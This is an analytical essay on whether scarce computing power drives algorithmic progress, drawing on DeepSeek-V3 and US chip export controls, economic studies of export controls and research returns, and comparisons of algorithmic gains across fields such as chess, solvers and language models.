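In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800 instead, a version of the H100 that complied with the rules. DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* gives the popular explanation for the model's low cost, that engineers without easy access to unlimited computing power turned to more efficient training methods.

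DeepSeek's own paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), explains that the H800 chip resembles the H100, but the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek had also designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". It was therefore limited mainly by communication between chips and by the number of chips.

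DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-V3 to send less data over the network, in response to the slower links. The model is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of its 256 specialized subnetworks. If those 8 are on 8 different machines, the program has to send the token over the network 8 times. DeepSeek put 32 subnetworks on each machine and let each token use at most four machines. The token then crosses the network at most four times, and copies travel to the subnetworks over the faster links inside each machine.

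The table lists this method with three larger savings.

| Method | What it reduces | Reported size | Reason Zhao and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per training token | 250 billion, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B | Training cost |
| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record of earlier text | Memory per token of context | 70 KB, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B | Memory grows more slowly than models do |
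| Training with 8-bit numbers | Memory for parameters | Half of what 16-bit numbers need | Memory and cost |
| Limit of four machines per token | Traffic between machines | At most four transfers instead of eight | The H800's links |

The reasons for the three largest savings apply to any developer. Mixture-of-experts models suit the H800 badly because they need a lot of communication between chips, so the export rules made the main compute-saving method harder to use. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around this. They also avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training and had the chips calculate while data was in transit.

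According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at two dollars an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many hours (30.84 million) on the better H100 and performed about as well or worse. Multiplying operations per token by training tokens gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama, so nearly all of the gap comes from the mixture-of-experts design.

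A 10-fold gain over Llama is a smaller gain over the best published methods, because Meta had chosen not to use a mixture of experts. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures.

DeepSeek dropped the limit of four machines per token in DeepSeek-V4, so the method most clearly traceable to the export rules was temporary. The company's training compute also kept growing. Judging by the parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens, the largest V4 model took roughly three times as much compute to train as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* puts that model three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

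### Skill, borrowed ideas and chips bought in time

DeepSeek's results have at least three other explanations besides scarcity.

Skill is one explanation for DeepSeek's success. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer's work on machine learning and on getting the most out of its computers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China, so DeepSeek had many strong candidates to hire from. All Chinese developers faced the same export rules, but DeepSeek stood out at the time, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

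Developers with limited compute also borrow from others. In a catalog of 17 published innovations that DeepSeek-V3 used, DeepSeek had developed five, and even that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work more than others'. Many of the rest came from American companies with plenty of compute. A developer can also borrow through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3 learned this way from DeepSeek's own R1 model. In April 2026 testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories push for efficiency "largely out of necessity". He also described distillation as a way for them to cope with limited compute, and cited an Anthropic report that attributes large distillation campaigns to several of them. Some of the efficiency then comes from somebody else's computation, as with the speech recognizers that reuse language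 models.

The last explanation is that compute was less scarce than it seems. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the US Commerce Department realized within a month that the H800 undermined its rules, but did not ban it until October 2023. With an earlier ban, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which RAND rates as 6.7 times worse than the H100 in computational performance. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese companies that still obtained controlled chips, and others that trained strong models on weaker, permitted ones.

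Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 percent, about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have. Their trade categories include more than AI chips, so the supply of AI chips probably fell by more. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licenses for chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200, with a cap on total sales, as *The economics of compute export controls* describes.

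DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A real chip shortage could still explain only part of what its engineers achieved. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly attributes the company's success partly to flaws in the early export controls and partly to technical breakthroughs.

### What economists have measured

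*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese and American publications. After the 2022 U.S. export controls, Chinese research shifted relative to American research toward topics that save compute, including compressing models, running them with less computation, running them on small devices, and adapting them by retraining only a few parameters.

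The incentive explanation predicts this shift, but the evidence is only a correlation. ChatGPT appeared about seven weeks after the controls and changed research priorities everywhere, quite possibly by different amounts in the two countries. Most of the topics also concern using or adapting finished models rather than training new ones. Like Popp's patent shares, relative emphasis can show a change of direction but not whether the work succeeded.

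Stronger causal evidence comes from an older policy. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. It had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18 of them before the rule took effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones:

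| Outcome for firms that had imported restricted products | Change |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled imports from the United States | −89.5% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications, total | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in related technologies | +65.1% |

A shortage imposed from outside increased the total amount of innovation and changed its direction. Patenting on unrelated subjects rose by 41.6 percent, so the firms did much more than replace the missing products. Their Chinese suppliers concentrated on replacement and filed more than four times as many patent applications related to the restricted goods.

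But replacing an input is different from using less of it. A comparable response to the chip controls might be more research at Huawei on making AI chips, with no effect on algorithms. Patent counts are also a poor measure of the quality of the inventions, and the 2007 rule covered ordinary industrial goods as well as electronics.

### How much compute new ideas needed

Scarcity can also slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

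The 36 innovations varied widely in how much computation they took. All the models in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips, while DeepSeek's latent attention took 1.6 × 10²³. Nine of the innovations used almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Some of those nine still required hundreds of chips at once, because they were designed to coordinate many chips.

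Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on computation. About half would have been possible with no more computation than GPT-2's training used, and about half on eight H100 chips, the hardware used in the speedrun. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries.

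This count weights every innovation equally, though their value differs enormously. The transformer and the Chinchilla study brought the largest gains that grow with compute. The transformer fits easily under the cap, but the Chinchilla study took about 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds it.

DeepSeek used a lot of computation to develop its own compute-saving methods. Four of its five inventions in the catalog are among the eight that used the most. Together the five used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of what the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took. Part of the reason is that they are recent, since the computation behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware price-performance improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

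Barnett's figures understate the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and most later checks that a method still helps in large models. Researchers may also have needed less compute than they used, since with less available they would have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner. Barnett adds that strict caps on compute might push researchers toward methods that need less of it both to develop and to use. His data can't show whether this would happen, because the leading laboratories in his sample had relatively plentiful compute.

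If the growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100 chips, and about 10²⁴ FLOP if it needs full experiments at all. A compute cap that did not hinder past research would then restrict new research much more.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

A laboratory short of chips could compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

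The estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers is based on how companies respond to prices. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, so a company that can substitute easily should have bought far more compute per researcher. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, because that may be what matters. These experiments get larger as the model does. With this measure, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

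The same data can support both answers. In an invented example, wages at a company stay constant, the price per FLOP halves, each researcher gets four times as much compute, and the company's largest model takes eight times as much compute to train as before.

| | Counting FLOP | Counting experiments near full size |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls to half | Rises fourfold |
| Units per researcher | Rise fourfold | Fall to half |
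| Elasticity | 2 | 0.5 |

The left column is more accurate if small tests predict the results of large runs well, and the right column is more accurate if they don't.

The data cannot show whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, which would make compute and researchers mild complements.

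The speedrun and DeepSeek offer some indirect evidence on how far small tests can be trusted. After Moonshot modified it, Muon worked in models thousands of times larger than the one its inventors used. DeepSeek tests each new method thoroughly on small models, tunes it a little at large scale, and then commits all its resources to a single full run. But its tests of 8-bit training used models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The larger of these is about a third the size of DeepSeek-V3, and few university laboratories could afford tests at that scale.

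The question remains open in economic models of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the factors that could limit algorithmic progress even if AI systems did much of the researchers' work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models only the substitution of AI labor for human labor and leaves experimental compute to later research.

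## Comparing the fields

A contest or a company can show that people sometimes respond to scarce compute by saving it, but testing whether algorithms usually contribute most where compute is scarce requires comparing figures from many fields.

The table lists fields roughly by how fast their compute budgets grew, with poker last because its budgets fell. Yearly rates spread each total evenly over its period, and growth in compute includes growth due to cheaper hardware. A question mark means a cell rests on weak evidence, such as an expert's round number, an assumption or a long extrapolation.

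Mixed integer programming appears twice because estimates of its progress differ so much. Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold gain between 2001 and 2020, while *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on the same hardware.

| Field | Compute for one run | Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share | Does the gain grow with scale? |
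|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | Up to hours on a desktop | 16% | 12% | 42% | Not measured |
| Mixed integer programming, 2001–2020 | Up to hours on a desktop | 16% | 22% | 57% | Yes? |
| Mixed integer programming, 1991–2015 | One ordinary machine? | 41%? | 76%? | 62%? | Not measured |
| Chess engines, 2013–2021 | Seconds per game on a desktop | 30% | 54% | 63% | Yes? |
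| SAT solvers, 1999–2019 | 15 minutes on one machine | 41%? | 41%? | 50%? | Yes |
| Small language models, ten years | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 41%, cheaper hardware only | 35–54%? | 46–56%? | Yes, so it is small here |
| NanoGPT speedrun, counted from GPT-2 | 11 chip-minutes | 41%, cheaper hardware only | 60–70%? | 59%? | Unknown |
| Speech recognition, 1976–2014 | One laboratory computer | 44% | Not measured | Unknown | Yes? |
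| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP | Slow, then fast? | 72–150% | About 45%? | Little, over a tenfold range |
| Simulation, 25 to 36 years | The largest machines | 100%? | 60–115%? | 40–53%? | Yes, by formula |
| Largest language models, 2012–2023 | 10²² FLOP by 2023 | 310% | 110–180%? | 34–42%? | Yes? |
| Poker, 2016–2018 | 2 million core-hours, then 700 | Fell | At least 600-fold in two years? | Not meaningful | Unknown |

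### The three readings

The arithmetic reading explains the largest language models well. Their budgets doubled about nine times as often as those in mixed integer programming after 2001, while their algorithmic efficiency doubled four to five times as often. So algorithms account for a smaller share of the progress in language models, even though they improved much faster there. Image classification also fits, because algorithms' share fell as researchers scaled up.

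Linear programming does not fit the pattern. Its computing budgets grew as slowly as any in the table, yet algorithms supplied less than half of its progress. Simulation is an exception in the other direction, since algorithms supplied about half of its progress even though its budgets roughly doubled every year.

To remove the effect of different budgets, we can recalculate the shares as if compute had grown at the pace of Moore's law, 41 percent a year, in every field:

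| Field | Share with its own growth in compute | Share with 41% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 42% | 24% |
| Mixed integer programming, 2001–2020 | 57% | 36% |
| Chess engines | 63% | 56% |
| Simulation | 40–53% | 57–69% |
| Image classification | About 45% | 61–73% |
| Largest language models | 34–42% | 68–75% |

The order almost reverses, and the compute-rich fields now have the largest shares. This recalculation overstates their shares, because some of their algorithmic gain came from growth in their budgets. Small language models had no such growth, and their share is only 46 to 56 percent.

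For the incentive reading to hold, the yearly gain itself must be larger where compute is scarce, but in the table it is mostly larger where compute is plentiful. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this reading best, with gains of 60 to 70 percent a year on a tiny budget, compared with 35 to 54 percent for small language models in general. The two figures are based on different reference algorithms and years, so the gap may mean little. Speech recognition partly fits, because people with slow machines invented beam search and other ways to save computation, but nobody has measured the total gain.

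Mixed integer programming does not fit the incentive explanation well. Its yearly gain from better algorithms seems to have fallen from about 76 percent to 22 percent, while a typical run still used one ordinary machine, so a change in scarcity is unlikely to explain the drop. Some of the drop probably comes from different ways of counting problems that the old solvers could not finish, and researchers may also have used up the easier ideas.

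In simulation and the largest language models, the people with the biggest machines improved algorithms fastest, which does not fit the claim that algorithms contribute most where computing power is scarce. A literature review published by Epoch AI found that the largest advances in language models took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer is a partial exception, since its inventors needed only one machine with eight chips.

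The technology reading has the least support. No whole field in the table fits it, and better algorithms seem to help more at larger scale in SAT solving, mixed integer programming, chess, simulation, speech recognition and language models. The evidence for the reading comes from individual techniques, such as pretraining in speech recognition and perhaps filtered training data for language models.

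### How much compute explains in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, uses a different method from the studies behind the table. For each of five fields, they collected records of performance and the compute used to achieve it, and fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute. They calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explains and attributed the rest to other factors, including algorithms that improved independently of compute.

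Two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so the researchers also compared changes in performance between consecutive observations with changes in compute. The last column of the next table shows the results of this stricter test.

| Field | Growth in compute per year | Effect of ten times more compute | Variation explained | Variation in changes explained |
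|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 more Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 95% | 246 more Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 51% | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 0–37% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 70% | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

In the stricter test, compute explains much less except in protein folding, where the result rests on four changes between five programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso point out that the test captures only immediate gains from compute, whereas people may need time to learn to use a new machine. Year-to-year records are also noisy, so a low figure does not mean compute had little effect.

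The claim that compute caused the progress is based mainly on experiments within the fields. American weather forecasters, for instance, test whether more compute would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Organizations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which would be odd if the machines did not help. Chess after 1997 is a possible exception, because hardware became cheaper and people had less reason to check that it was worth the money.

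These percentages do not measure how much of the progress came from algorithms. If algorithms and compute both improve steadily, a line fitted to compute alone also picks up the effect of the algorithms. The chess estimate uses positions examined per second as its measure of compute, so better code that examined positions faster on the same machine counted as more compute.

For chess, a rough correction lowers compute's share of progress from 88 to 74 percent. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2019. Deep Blue's developers had estimated that a tenfold faster machine adds about 200 points. At that rate, compute growing 38 percent a year would add about 28 points a year. The corrected share is still far from Hippke's result for 2013 to 2021, in which algorithms supplied about two thirds of the progress. The studies cover different periods and measured compute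 differently.

The five fields do not fit the scarcity hypothesis. Compute grew most slowly in chess, where it explains 88 percent of the variation, and more than twice as fast in Go, where it explains only 49 percent. The arithmetic reading would predict the opposite. The data on protein folding and oil exploration are too limited to help. Only five of around 200 protein folding papers allowed an estimate of compute, and the oil figures cover a single company because the data for three others were too sparse or looked unreliable.

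### Returns to research effort

The scarcity hypothesis also holds that work on algorithms yields the most progress for the effort where budgets are small. Testing this requires knowing how much effort went into each field, which the algorithmic share does not measure.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a formula from the economics of growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

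The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A, and I is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder improvement becomes as algorithms get better, λ measures how much extra input speeds up progress, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is the *return to research effort*. If r is 2, doubling research input eventually makes algorithms four times as efficient.

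If input and efficiency both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. This shortcut can mislead. For the chess engine Stockfish, efficiency grew 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew 23 percent a year, which gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full formula to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency gave an r of 0.83.

Each of the other fields had only one measured rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues combined that rate with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the exponents, and used the number of people publishing on each subject as the research input.

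| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research effort | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Not constant | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Fields with small computing budgets give mixed support to the scarcity hypothesis. SAT solvers have a high return, but linear programming and Stockfish have the lowest returns. The 90 percent intervals for all four fields include every return between 1.28 and 2.42, so the fields could all have the same return.

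The figure for SAT solvers also depends on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues had no measured doubling time for it, so they assumed that algorithms had kept pace with Moore's law, because Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. If efficiency had doubled every four years instead, the shortcut would give an r of about 2.1 rather than 4.2. The figure for reinforcement learning measures how much experience a program needs to learn a task, not how much compute it needs.

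The table implies that the number of people publishing grew by 7 or 8 percent a year in linear programming and SAT solving, but by well over 50 percent a year in computer vision. Much of the difference in algorithmic progress between these fields may therefore come from how many people worked on them. Popular fields tend to attract researchers and money for compute, which would help explain why the yearly algorithmic gain is larger in the compute-rich fields.

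Erdil and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they measure research input, and that they may have missed other inputs, including compute for experiments. Research effort may also respond to how promising a field looks. Economists would normally deal with this by finding something that changes research effort without otherwise affecting progress, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable for Stockfish.

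### Few fields, and mostly successful ones

The main table gives an algorithmic share for only seven distinct fields, and the two with the fastest-growing budgets, simulation and language models, strongly affect any pattern in it. Most of these fields are subject to the bias toward fast progress that Grace warned about. She also suspected that easily measured qualities improve faster than others, partly because researchers use the measurements to guide their work.

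Sherry and Thompson criticize the US president's science advisers for reporting that algorithms had far outpaced processors "in many areas" when their evidence came only from linear solvers. In Sherry and Thompson's own sample, the best algorithm for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum became a million times faster for lists of a million numbers, while algorithms for some other problems improved more slowly than hardware. A different choice of seven fields could easily give a different pattern.

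Uncertainty in individual cells could also change the order of the fields. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup of mixed integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, from algorithms and hardware together. If hardware supplied a factor of 20, as Koch and colleagues measured, algorithms contributed 57 to 78 percent.

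Estimates for language models are no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates, including their margins of error, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, which includes gains from better data and from training after pretraining, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. With computing budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, the best guess gives algorithms a 62 percent share of progress, and the interval gives 33 to 73 percent. At 62 percent, the largest language models would have about the same share as mixed integer programming and chess, and the arithmetic reading would lose its best example.

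Other differences between the fields could also produce the pattern. Neural networks can use thousands of chips at once far more effectively than SAT solvers can, so hardware partly determines which fields' computing budgets can grow. A shortage of recordings or labeled images can keep a field's computing budget small regardless of the price of computing. Benchmarks also become less informative over time, because developers tune their programs to familiar test problems and the best programs approach the highest possible score.

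### Budgets that respond to algorithms

Under the scarcity hypothesis, computing budgets affect algorithmic progress, but algorithmic progress can also affect budgets. Go is a clear case. A new search method, which judges a move by playing many random games from it, greatly improved Go programs after 2006. The creators of the program MoGo adopted the method and in 2008 began running it on supercomputers, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso. Spending on hardware jumped, and it peaked again when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

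Success can also reduce spending. The cost of chess machines peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, then fell because the goal of beating him had been met and people preferred cheaper systems. Poker budgets fell sharply after researchers found a better way to search.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives two reasons why better algorithms might raise AI budgets. Under the *performance effect*, larger training runs become more worthwhile because each unit of compute produces a better model. Under the *substitution effect*, cheaper AI can replace other things, such as human labor, so people buy more AI. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of fast algorithmic progress. This contradicts the idea that efficiency must reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase.

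The effect could reverse. Epoch AI argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of the economy's spending if this elasticity is above one, and a smaller share if it is below one. Spending on computers in general rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the economy in 2000, and then its share fell, perhaps because most people already had the computers they wanted.

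This feedback can produce the pattern that the scarcity hypothesis predicts. Suppose researchers in two fields each find an algorithm that is 10 times as efficient as the previous one. In the first field, the algorithm makes large runs worth paying for, and compute budgets grow 100-fold. In the second, larger runs still achieve little, and compute budgets only double, because hardware gets cheaper. The algorithmic share of progress is 33 percent in the first field and 77 percent in the second, although the algorithms improved equally. The first field's algorithm was arguably more valuable, because it also made the extra compute useful.

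When two things grow steadily together, it is hard to determine which caused the other. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with data on the whole US economy, where productivity and research effort had risen together so closely that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β. Compute budgets have often grown alongside improvements in algorithms in much the same way.

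Contests with fixed hardware are useful for measuring algorithms because compute budgets can't change in response to better algorithms. But fixing the hardware also determines in advance the share of progress that comes from algorithms, and the contests may attract people who enjoy saving compute. A better test would be a field where something unrelated to its algorithms suddenly cut compute budgets. The US chip controls came close, but their effects are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT.
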